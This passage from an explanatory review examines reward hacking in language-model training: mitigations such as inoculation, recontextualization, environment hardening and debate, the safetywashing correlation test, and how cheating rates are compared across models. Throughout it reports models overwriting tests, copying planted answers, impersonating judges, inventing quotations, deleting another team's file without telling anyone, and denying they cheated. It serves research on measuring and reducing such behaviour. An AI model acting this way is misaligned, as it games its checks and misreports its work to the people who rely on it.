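*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* used the same puzzle to compare inoculation with GRAFT. When every prompt allowed hacking, inoculation left some hacking and led to a lower solve rate than GRAFT, but the two methods matched on both measures when only half the prompts allowed it.

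Ward and colleagues also tested the models from the first version on other coding tasks. These are averages over three training runs, except for the starting model:

| Model | HumanEval: solved | HumanEval: hacked | LeetCode: hidden tests passed | LeetCode: hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61% | 1% | 29% | 12% |
| No mitigation | 45% | 29% | 20% | 63% |
| Inoculation prompting | 61% | 6% | 26% | 25% |

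Inoculation brought no clear gain in coding over the starting model and about doubled the hack rate on LeetCode, although it looks much better than no mitigation on both tasks. The HumanEval solve rate has a standard error of 7.8 points, so even a large gain or loss could have gone undetected.

### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation for the lower task performance is that a model that hacks gets less practice at solving the task. Ward and colleagues kept the model and the training settings the same and changed only the share of prompts that allowed hacking, setting it to half. On the other half, the prompt stated that the test file was read-only, and only a correct expression earned the task reward, so the model could learn the puzzle there even if it hacked at every other opportunity. All the mitigations reached about the same solve rate in this version, so the problem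 isn't specific to inoculation.

The same explanation fits the milder drawbacks in supervised fine-tuning, where the model's behavior doesn't determine its training examples. However, none of these studies tested this directly by using the same model, loophole and instruction for both kinds of training.

Prompt choice also matters. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that made the starting model misbehave more also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. Small wording changes could have a large effect. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

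The instruction's placement may explain part of the performance loss on LeetCode. In preliminary experiments, Wichers and colleagues found that models lost less capability when the instruction was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt. For LeetCode, all of the instructions were in the system prompt.

Wichers and colleagues found that none of the instructions made Qwen2-7B base hack before training, but the instructions still worked as inoculation. They suggest that this model followed instructions poorly at the start. Even so, the result doesn't fit the simple explanation that inoculation works because the model already obeys the request. Training length may also matter, since they found that inoculation sometimes weakened with more training.

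### Inoculation against wider misalignment

One of the best-known results on inoculation comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which found that inoculation made models that learn to hack less likely to also become deceptive or sabotage safety work. As *Steering RL Training* points out, the study did not investigate whether the model still learned to hack or how well it performed at test time. A model could hack just as often without generalizing to sabotage, so this result can't be plotted as hack rate against solve rate.

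Even the narrower finding depends on the test prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work had found that this instruction reduced misalignment under standard evaluation. But in the new tests, the model gave misaligned answers under various other system prompts, including benign ones. An inoculated model's hack rate therefore needs testing with several ordinary system prompts as well as with none.

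### Recontextualization

If inoculation lowers task performance because the model hacks instead of practicing the task, one solution is to request the hack only when updating the weights. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) generate responses with a prompt that discourages misbehavior. They then train the model as though those responses had answered a prompt that permits it.

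If the first prompt tells the model not to alter the tests, most of its responses will be honest attempts, so training can reinforce the correct ones. If a hack still earns a reward, the update associates it with permission to hack. The method requires no change to the reward and no labels for individual hacks.

Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualization prevented models from learning to overwrite evaluation functions, write special cases for incorrect tests, flatter users, or prioritize satisfying a grader over response quality.

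Recontextualization can still reduce learning. In an experiment that combined GRPO with a strong monitor, it lowered both the training reward and the true reward compared with standard training. Azarbal and colleagues argue only that it allows larger gains in training reward than regularization strong enough to prevent the same misbehavior. This argument compares mitigations with each other, and hacks can also raise training reward.

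### Closing the loophole

Environment hardening removes opportunities to hack without changing the model. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in May 2026, tested this approach on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models used tools for tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs.

In one task, an agent has to find certain IDs in a 50 MB log. OpenAI's o3 found a metadata file that already listed them and copied the answers. After hardening removed that file, the same agent solved the task honestly.

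Thaman tested four measures separately and together:

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Randomized file names or markers | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted access to files | 4.1% |
| Protected grader and strict output checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four in place, task success was 82.8%, compared with 83.2% originally. The paper describes this as no loss because the difference is not statistically significant, but that does not establish non-inferiority. The reported interval for the fall in exploits, 4.8 to 6.6 points, implies roughly 3,300 runs per condition. If we treat those runs as independent, the 95% interval for the loss in task success is about −1.4 to 2.2 points, which rules out a 3-point loss but not quite a 2-point one.

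Some runs count as both successful and exploitative, as when o3 copied the IDs. In the original environment, between 76.7% and 83.2% of runs succeeded without an exploit, depending on how many of the exploiting runs also passed. In the hardened environment, the range is 82.0% to 82.8%. The rate of success without an exploit could therefore have risen by as much as 6.1 points or fallen by as much as 1.2. Reporting that rate directly would show which happened.

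The exploit rates depend on rules that search each run's log for known kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. Undetected exploits could therefore be as common as detected exploits were before hardening.

Nobody retrained the models, so the drop from 6.5% to 0.8% reflects fewer opportunities to exploit the tasks. If the same models later worked in an environment with similar weaknesses, 6.5% would be the better prediction. Even that could be too low, because o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% on harder versions of the tasks with the same exploits available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited the standard tasks but exploited 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones, respectively. Neither Claude increase is significant on its own, but the rate rose for all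 13 models.

Hardening a training environment is different because it affects what the model learns, as it does for the clean-trained baseline. A developer has to test the model with the loophole open to find out whether that training changed its disposition to hack.

### Debate

Some tasks have no program that can check the answers, so developers use a judge model to supply the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the model being trained can hack it by learning what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a debate opponent can make this harder.

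A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained both as a solver, which answers a mathematics problem, and as a critic, which responds to the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It reads the solution and the critic's response, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. In the baseline, the judge sees only the solution.

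#### Measuring accuracy and hacking

The problems have reference answers, but neither the debate runs nor the baseline runs trained on them. Kenton and colleagues used them to measure task performance as the share of held-out problems with a correct final answer. For hacking, they tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

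*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number of correct answers it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. If the solver becomes more persuasive without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. The acceptance rate rises from 75% to 96%, accuracy stays at 70%, and the MCC falls to 0.20.

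The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, which a hack rate would not measure. But the MCC can fall without any hacking. If accuracy in the example rose to 90% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the MCC would drop from 0.63 to 0.53. A falling MCC is therefore much stronger evidence of hacking when accuracy is falling too.

#### What debate changed

The MCC and accuracy both fell in the baseline runs while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

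| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward from reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two peaks. Learning retained is instead measured from the starting model's score, which was slightly below 66.7%. If that score was 66%, debate retained 77% of the learning and the baseline retained 59%.

Finding those peaks requires the reference answers, which a developer using RLAIF wouldn't normally have. Comparing peaks favors the baseline, because a real developer might train well past its peak without noticing. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the 2-point difference in peaks.

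The difference in peaks is also uncertain. There were three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and one run with the reference answers. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but describes this as overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Even if every debate run beat every baseline run, a rank test on those seven runs would give a *p*-value of 0.057.

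Slower learning could explain some of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes would delay hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. Delay alone wouldn't explain a higher peak, but a lower learning rate might. Training the baseline at the lower rate and comparing the two methods' MCC at equal accuracy would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

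Other attempts to help the judge had larger drawbacks. Asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and hacking eventually became worse than in the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking.

Debate also needed a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote much longer responses and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, even with a word limit. Adding a rebuttal by the solver kept the judge more accurate and raised the solver's accuracy, although the rebuttals became more aggressive.

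## Safetywashing: when a safety score follows general capability

The experiments so far compared training runs that began from the same model. Public safety rankings compare models from different companies and years, and these models also differ in knowledge and reasoning ability. A newer model may get a better safety score only because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

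### Calculating a capabilities correlation

The method needs scores for one set of models on several capability benchmarks and on the safety benchmark in question.

1. Put the capability scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the matrix's first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its capabilities score.
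3. Express the safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. For jailbreaks, this is the share of attacks that fail.
4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, then calculate Spearman's correlation between the rankings. It is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks:

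| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Capabilities score | Ethics quiz | Runs without a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | −1.5 | 55% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 50% | −1.0 | 50% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 40% | −0.5 | 65% | 95% |
| D | 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 80% | 80% |
| E | 70% | 70% | 2.0 | 90% | 85% |

Both capability columns have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model A's rescaled scores are −0.71 and −1.41. For two positively correlated benchmarks, the first principal component weights each by 1/√2. Model A's capabilities score is therefore (−0.71 − 1.41)/√2 = −1.5.

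If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

On the ethics quiz, only A and B swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For runs without a hack, Σ*d*² is 22 and the correlation is −10%. A developer could expect a better quiz score just from training a more capable model, but not a better score on the hacking test.

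Five models are too few to rely on. Of the 120 possible orders, 10 give a correlation of 90% or stronger, positive or negative, so unrelated rankings would produce one about 8% of the time.

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. The capabilities scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, and the first principal component captured 71% of the variance. They repeated the analysis with 27 base models, which have had no chat training. They also correlated the safety scores with training compute for the 21 chat models where they could find or estimate it.

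### Which benchmarks follow capability

These are some of the correlations for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
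| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeps to rules when a user tries to mislead it | 16.1% |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks found by automated search | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, have been used in research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, but by this measure both are ordinary capability tests.

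A benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures. BBQ tests for social bias with ambiguous questions, where the right response is to say that the answer is unknown. It also includes versions with enough information to answer, which check ordinary comprehension. The correlation with general capability is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the answerable ones. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported results on the answerable questions as a safety metric.

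A model can also know what is right without doing it. More capable models did better on the ETHICS benchmark but were more sycophantic. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same gap in reward hacking, where models disavowed cheating when asked about it but cheated on their tasks anyway.

### Separating two quantities in one score

The clearest case of safetywashing in the paper comes from calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. It is the sum of two terms:

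Brier score = average of (confidence − accuracy)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Here, accuracy is the share of correct answers among those given with the same confidence. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is 99% confident in every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is much better, at about 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

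Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of its calibration term alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare several methods on one model, but they doubt that researchers will keep to such restrictions. Early research on image recognition under distortion used metrics that adjusted for capability, but later work returned to metrics that didn't. They therefore recommend benchmarks that separate safety from capability by design. They also ask the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how scores correlate with capability, and developers to claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved relative to capability. Because training methods change, they want these checks repeated regularly.

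### Objections to the correlation test

A correlation across models doesn't show that capability causes the safety score. A company that spends more on training may also spend more on safety, which would improve both. Among base models, capability still had a correlation of 69.7% with TruthfulQA and −65.6% with sycophancy, so chat training can't be the whole explanation. But the stronger base models may also have had better data.

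The 26 chat models are also not independent. They belong to nine families, and eight of the models are versions of Qwen1.5. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% interval from about 0% to 69%. If each family counted as only one observation, the interval would run from about −39% to 85%. The sample is therefore too small to separate correlations just above the 40% cutoff from those just below it. The highest correlations are more reliable. TruthfulQA's 81%, for example, would be clearly positive in both cases. Calculating the correlation within a family would help, because its members share much of their training and differ mainly in size.

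A more basic objection is that capability can make a model safer. If a stronger model gives patients fewer false answers, they benefit whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues largely grant this, and argue that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. They add that overall risk can still rise, because greater capability also brings more knowledge about weapons. This is a good argument about where to direct research. The reduction in false answers is still real, although a high correlation between safety and capability scores casts doubt on who or what deserves credit for it.

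As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation with general capability doesn't make a safety benchmark valid. Scoring models by coin flips would give a correlation near zero. Noise also pulls a real benchmark's correlation toward zero. The measured correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the share of the score's variance that reflects real differences between models. If the true correlation is 80% and the reliability is 20%, the measured correlation is about 36%, which would count as low.

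A benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability because it rewards models that do nothing useful. In the version of TruthfulQA where models write their own answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Among chat models, the truthfulness score had a 32.8% correlation with capability, which rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative.

### When a weaker model looks safer

Scores on the WMDP weapons benchmarks have a correlation of −87.5% with general capability, so weaker models tend to get better scores. Ren and colleagues consider these benchmarks resistant to safetywashing because a developer can't improve the score by making a model more capable. But a method that damaged a model's general knowledge would probably improve its score.

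A strong correlation between a safety score and general capability, in either direction, is a reason to report capability next to the safety score. A safety gain may come from extra capability when the correlation is positive, or from lost capability when it is negative, as when a mitigation lowers hacking by stopping a model from learning.

### Hack rates across model releases

Hack rates could rise or fall as capability increases. The hack rate over all responses is the share of problems a model leaves unsolved multiplied by its hack rate on those problems. A stronger model leaves fewer problems unsolved, but it may also find exploits that a weaker one would miss.

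Suppose an old model solves 50 of 100 problems and hacks 40% of the rest, for a hack rate of 20%. A new model solves 90 and also hacks 40% of the rest, so its hack rate is 4%. The rate has fallen by 80%, although both models hack equally often when they don't solve a problem. If the new model then gets harder problems, solves only half of them and still hacks 40% of the rest, its rate returns to 20%.

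This may be why Anthropic's stronger models hacked less in *EvilGenie*, as Gabor and colleagues acknowledge. A task that no model can solve removes this ambiguity. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they cannot beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in only 36% of its 123 runs.

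More recent releases show no steady trend in one test by the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 on five frontier models in cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). According to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The differences among the GPT models are small and could easily be chance. The institute believes that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, and not only on its capability.

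These tests also measure somewhat different things. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes *ImpossibleBench* as a test of whether a model can fake success when no solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*'s own tasks have honest solutions, so they measure how inclined a model is to take a shortcut it doesn't need. A stronger model could easily do worse on one test and better on the other.

Hacking can also distort the capability scores. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* notes that on long software tasks with no check for exploits, an agent that hacks gets a higher completion score.

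### Varying the difficulty of a task

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of difficulty directly. They gave models text-based games and a simulated file system, and planted hacks whose use a program can detect. One is a hidden file containing the solution, and the program flags any attempt to read it. Another is a bug in the game's code, such as one that lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi.

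The difficulty experiment used Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, each at five levels. Harder levels had fewer guesses in Wordle, more disks in Tower of Hanoi and a more thorough starting shuffle in the 15-puzzle. Five models played ten games at each level of each game. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games.

This is better evidence about difficulty than a comparison of releases, because the model and the available hacks stayed the same. But each setting had only ten games, so the standard error of a single hack rate can be as high as 16 percentage points. Harder puzzles can also take longer, which gives a model more time to find a hack. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and at least 63 with six. This explanation doesn't fit Wordle, though, where the harder levels allow fewer guesses.

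Roth and colleagues also varied how hard it was to find the solution file. At the easiest level, the prompt included its location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and its key was in another directory. Models hacked less when the file was harder to reach. Testing at the easiest level helps separate a model's willingness to cheat from its skill at finding exploits.

Their main leaderboard covers 12 models on 21 games. It gives each model's hack rate and its hack-free win rate, the share of games it won among those where it didn't hack. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average hack rate, at 8.5%, and won 52.3% of its hack-free games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest hack-free win rate, at 58.3%, and a hack rate of 9.5%. Those two models make up the Pareto frontier.

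We can use the leaderboard for a rough version of the safetywashing test, with the hack-free win rate in place of a capabilities score. These correlations use the hack rate itself, so a positive number means that stronger players hacked more:

| Hacks counted | Correlation of hack rate with hack-free win rate |
|---|---|
| Reading a hidden solution | 53% |
| Exploiting a bug in the game | −42% |
| Average over all four types of hack | 22% |

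With 12 models, a correlation must be above about 59% or below about -59% to be statistically significant, and none of these is. Still, they don't support the idea that hacking simply falls as models improve. The negative correlation may even come from mistakes, since Roth and colleagues warn that weaker models may trigger a bug by accident. An agent may also open a solution file while exploring, because the leaderboard prompts didn't forbid it.

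The hack-free win rate is a flawed measure of skill. If a model hacks mainly on difficult games, dropping the hacked games leaves mostly easier ones and raises its win rate. Discarding runs based on their outcome causes this selection problem. Having the model play the same games with no hacks available would measure its skill better.

The leaderboard also measures hack rate per set of three consecutive games rather than per game, and counts a set as hacked if the model hacks in any of them. In a separate Wordle experiment with ten games in a row, models that hacked once almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", although a simpler explanation is that the models then knew where to find the answer. Either way, hack rates from short and long sessions aren't comparable.

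A follow-up, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), plants detectable hacks in more realistic coding and terminal tasks. It tests whether a prompt can prevent exploits it doesn't mention as well as those it does.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public ranking of models on 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines its reward hacking score as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these results:

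| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places out of 20. The scores are very uncertain, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%.

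The score, as Gray Swan defines it, does not adjust for how many tasks an agent completes honestly or how difficult the tasks are for that agent. Every model faces the same scenarios, so a stronger model may cheat less because the scenarios are easier for it. The tracker also uses capability scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but showing both scores in a chart would not remove the effect of capability from the cheating rate.

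Suppose Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheat equally often on tasks they don't complete honestly. For greater capability alone to lower the overall cheating rate from 14.1% to 4.1%, the number of tasks the model doesn't complete honestly would have to fall by 71%. That is a large improvement for half a version number, but it isn't impossible if the tasks are fairly easy. To explain the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way, Astra would have to complete almost 99% of the tasks honestly.

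Difficulty probably matters less in some scenarios than in others. In one that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using and didn't report it. Leaving the file alone and explaining the problem would have taken very little skill. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored worse than all four open-weight models, which is hard to explain by capability alone unless they are the weakest of the six. So the low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic probably partly reflect better training, but the ranking doesn't show how much.

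A capable model might also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which would lower the measured cheating rate without changing how the model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this awareness among the issues with fixed sets of evaluation tasks.

### Comparing models at matched difficulty

An experimenter can remove a stronger model's advantage by comparing models on problems that are equally hard for each model. Each model first attempts every problem several times with the loophole closed. The experimenter groups the problems by how often that model solves them, then opens the loophole and measures the hack rate in each group.

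Here is an invented example with 100 problems:

| Model's own solve rate, loophole closed | Old model: problems | Old model: hack rate | New model: problems | New model: hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 50 | 40% | 10 | 50% |
| 20–80% | 30 | 10% | 20 | 10% |
| Above 80% | 20 | 0% | 70 | 0% |
| All problems | 100 | 23% | 100 | 7% |

The new model hacks much less overall, but at equal difficulty it hacks at least as often as the old one. If its problems had the old model's mix of difficulty, its hack rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 28%.

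A company that replaces the old model with the new one and keeps the work the same should expect hacking to fall from 23% to 7%. If it plans to give the new model harder work, 28% is a better estimate, though this assumes that new problems would offer similar loopholes, which may not be true.

The comparison also depends on the few problems that the new model rarely solves. Ten problems are too few for a reliable estimate, so the experimenter should add harder ones until both models have enough in every group. The attempts used for grouping should be separate from those used to measure hacking. Otherwise, a problem could look hard just because the model was unlucky. Even then, the problems that the new model rarely solves are harder than those the older model rarely solves, and may involve more code to exploit.

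A simpler option is to use tasks that neither model can solve, as in the chess experiment. Both models then have a solve rate of zero, but the result doesn't show how either behaves when honest work could succeed.

### One mitigation and many models

A correlation across models describes a benchmark and a particular set of models, so it can't show what a given mitigation did. The effect of a mitigation is the difference between training runs that share a starting model and setup. In the Countdown-Code experiment, the stricter prompt reduced hacking but left the model unable to solve any puzzles. That prompt would have been a bad mitigation even if hacking had no correlation with capability across all released models.

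Even if hacking correlates strongly with capability across releases, a mitigation could still reduce it for reasons other than capability. GRAFT, for example, led to far less hacking than a control that solved about as many puzzles.

The trend across models reflects every difference between them, including their data and safety training, so it can't replace a control run. In the five-model example, each extra unit of capabilities score goes with about 11 more points on the ethics quiz. If a new training method raised model C's capabilities score by one unit and its quiz score from 65% to 76%, the whole gain would match the trend. But the gain could have been larger or smaller if only model C's capability had changed. Training model C to the same capability without the new method would measure that directly, which is the reason for matching on task performance within an experiment.
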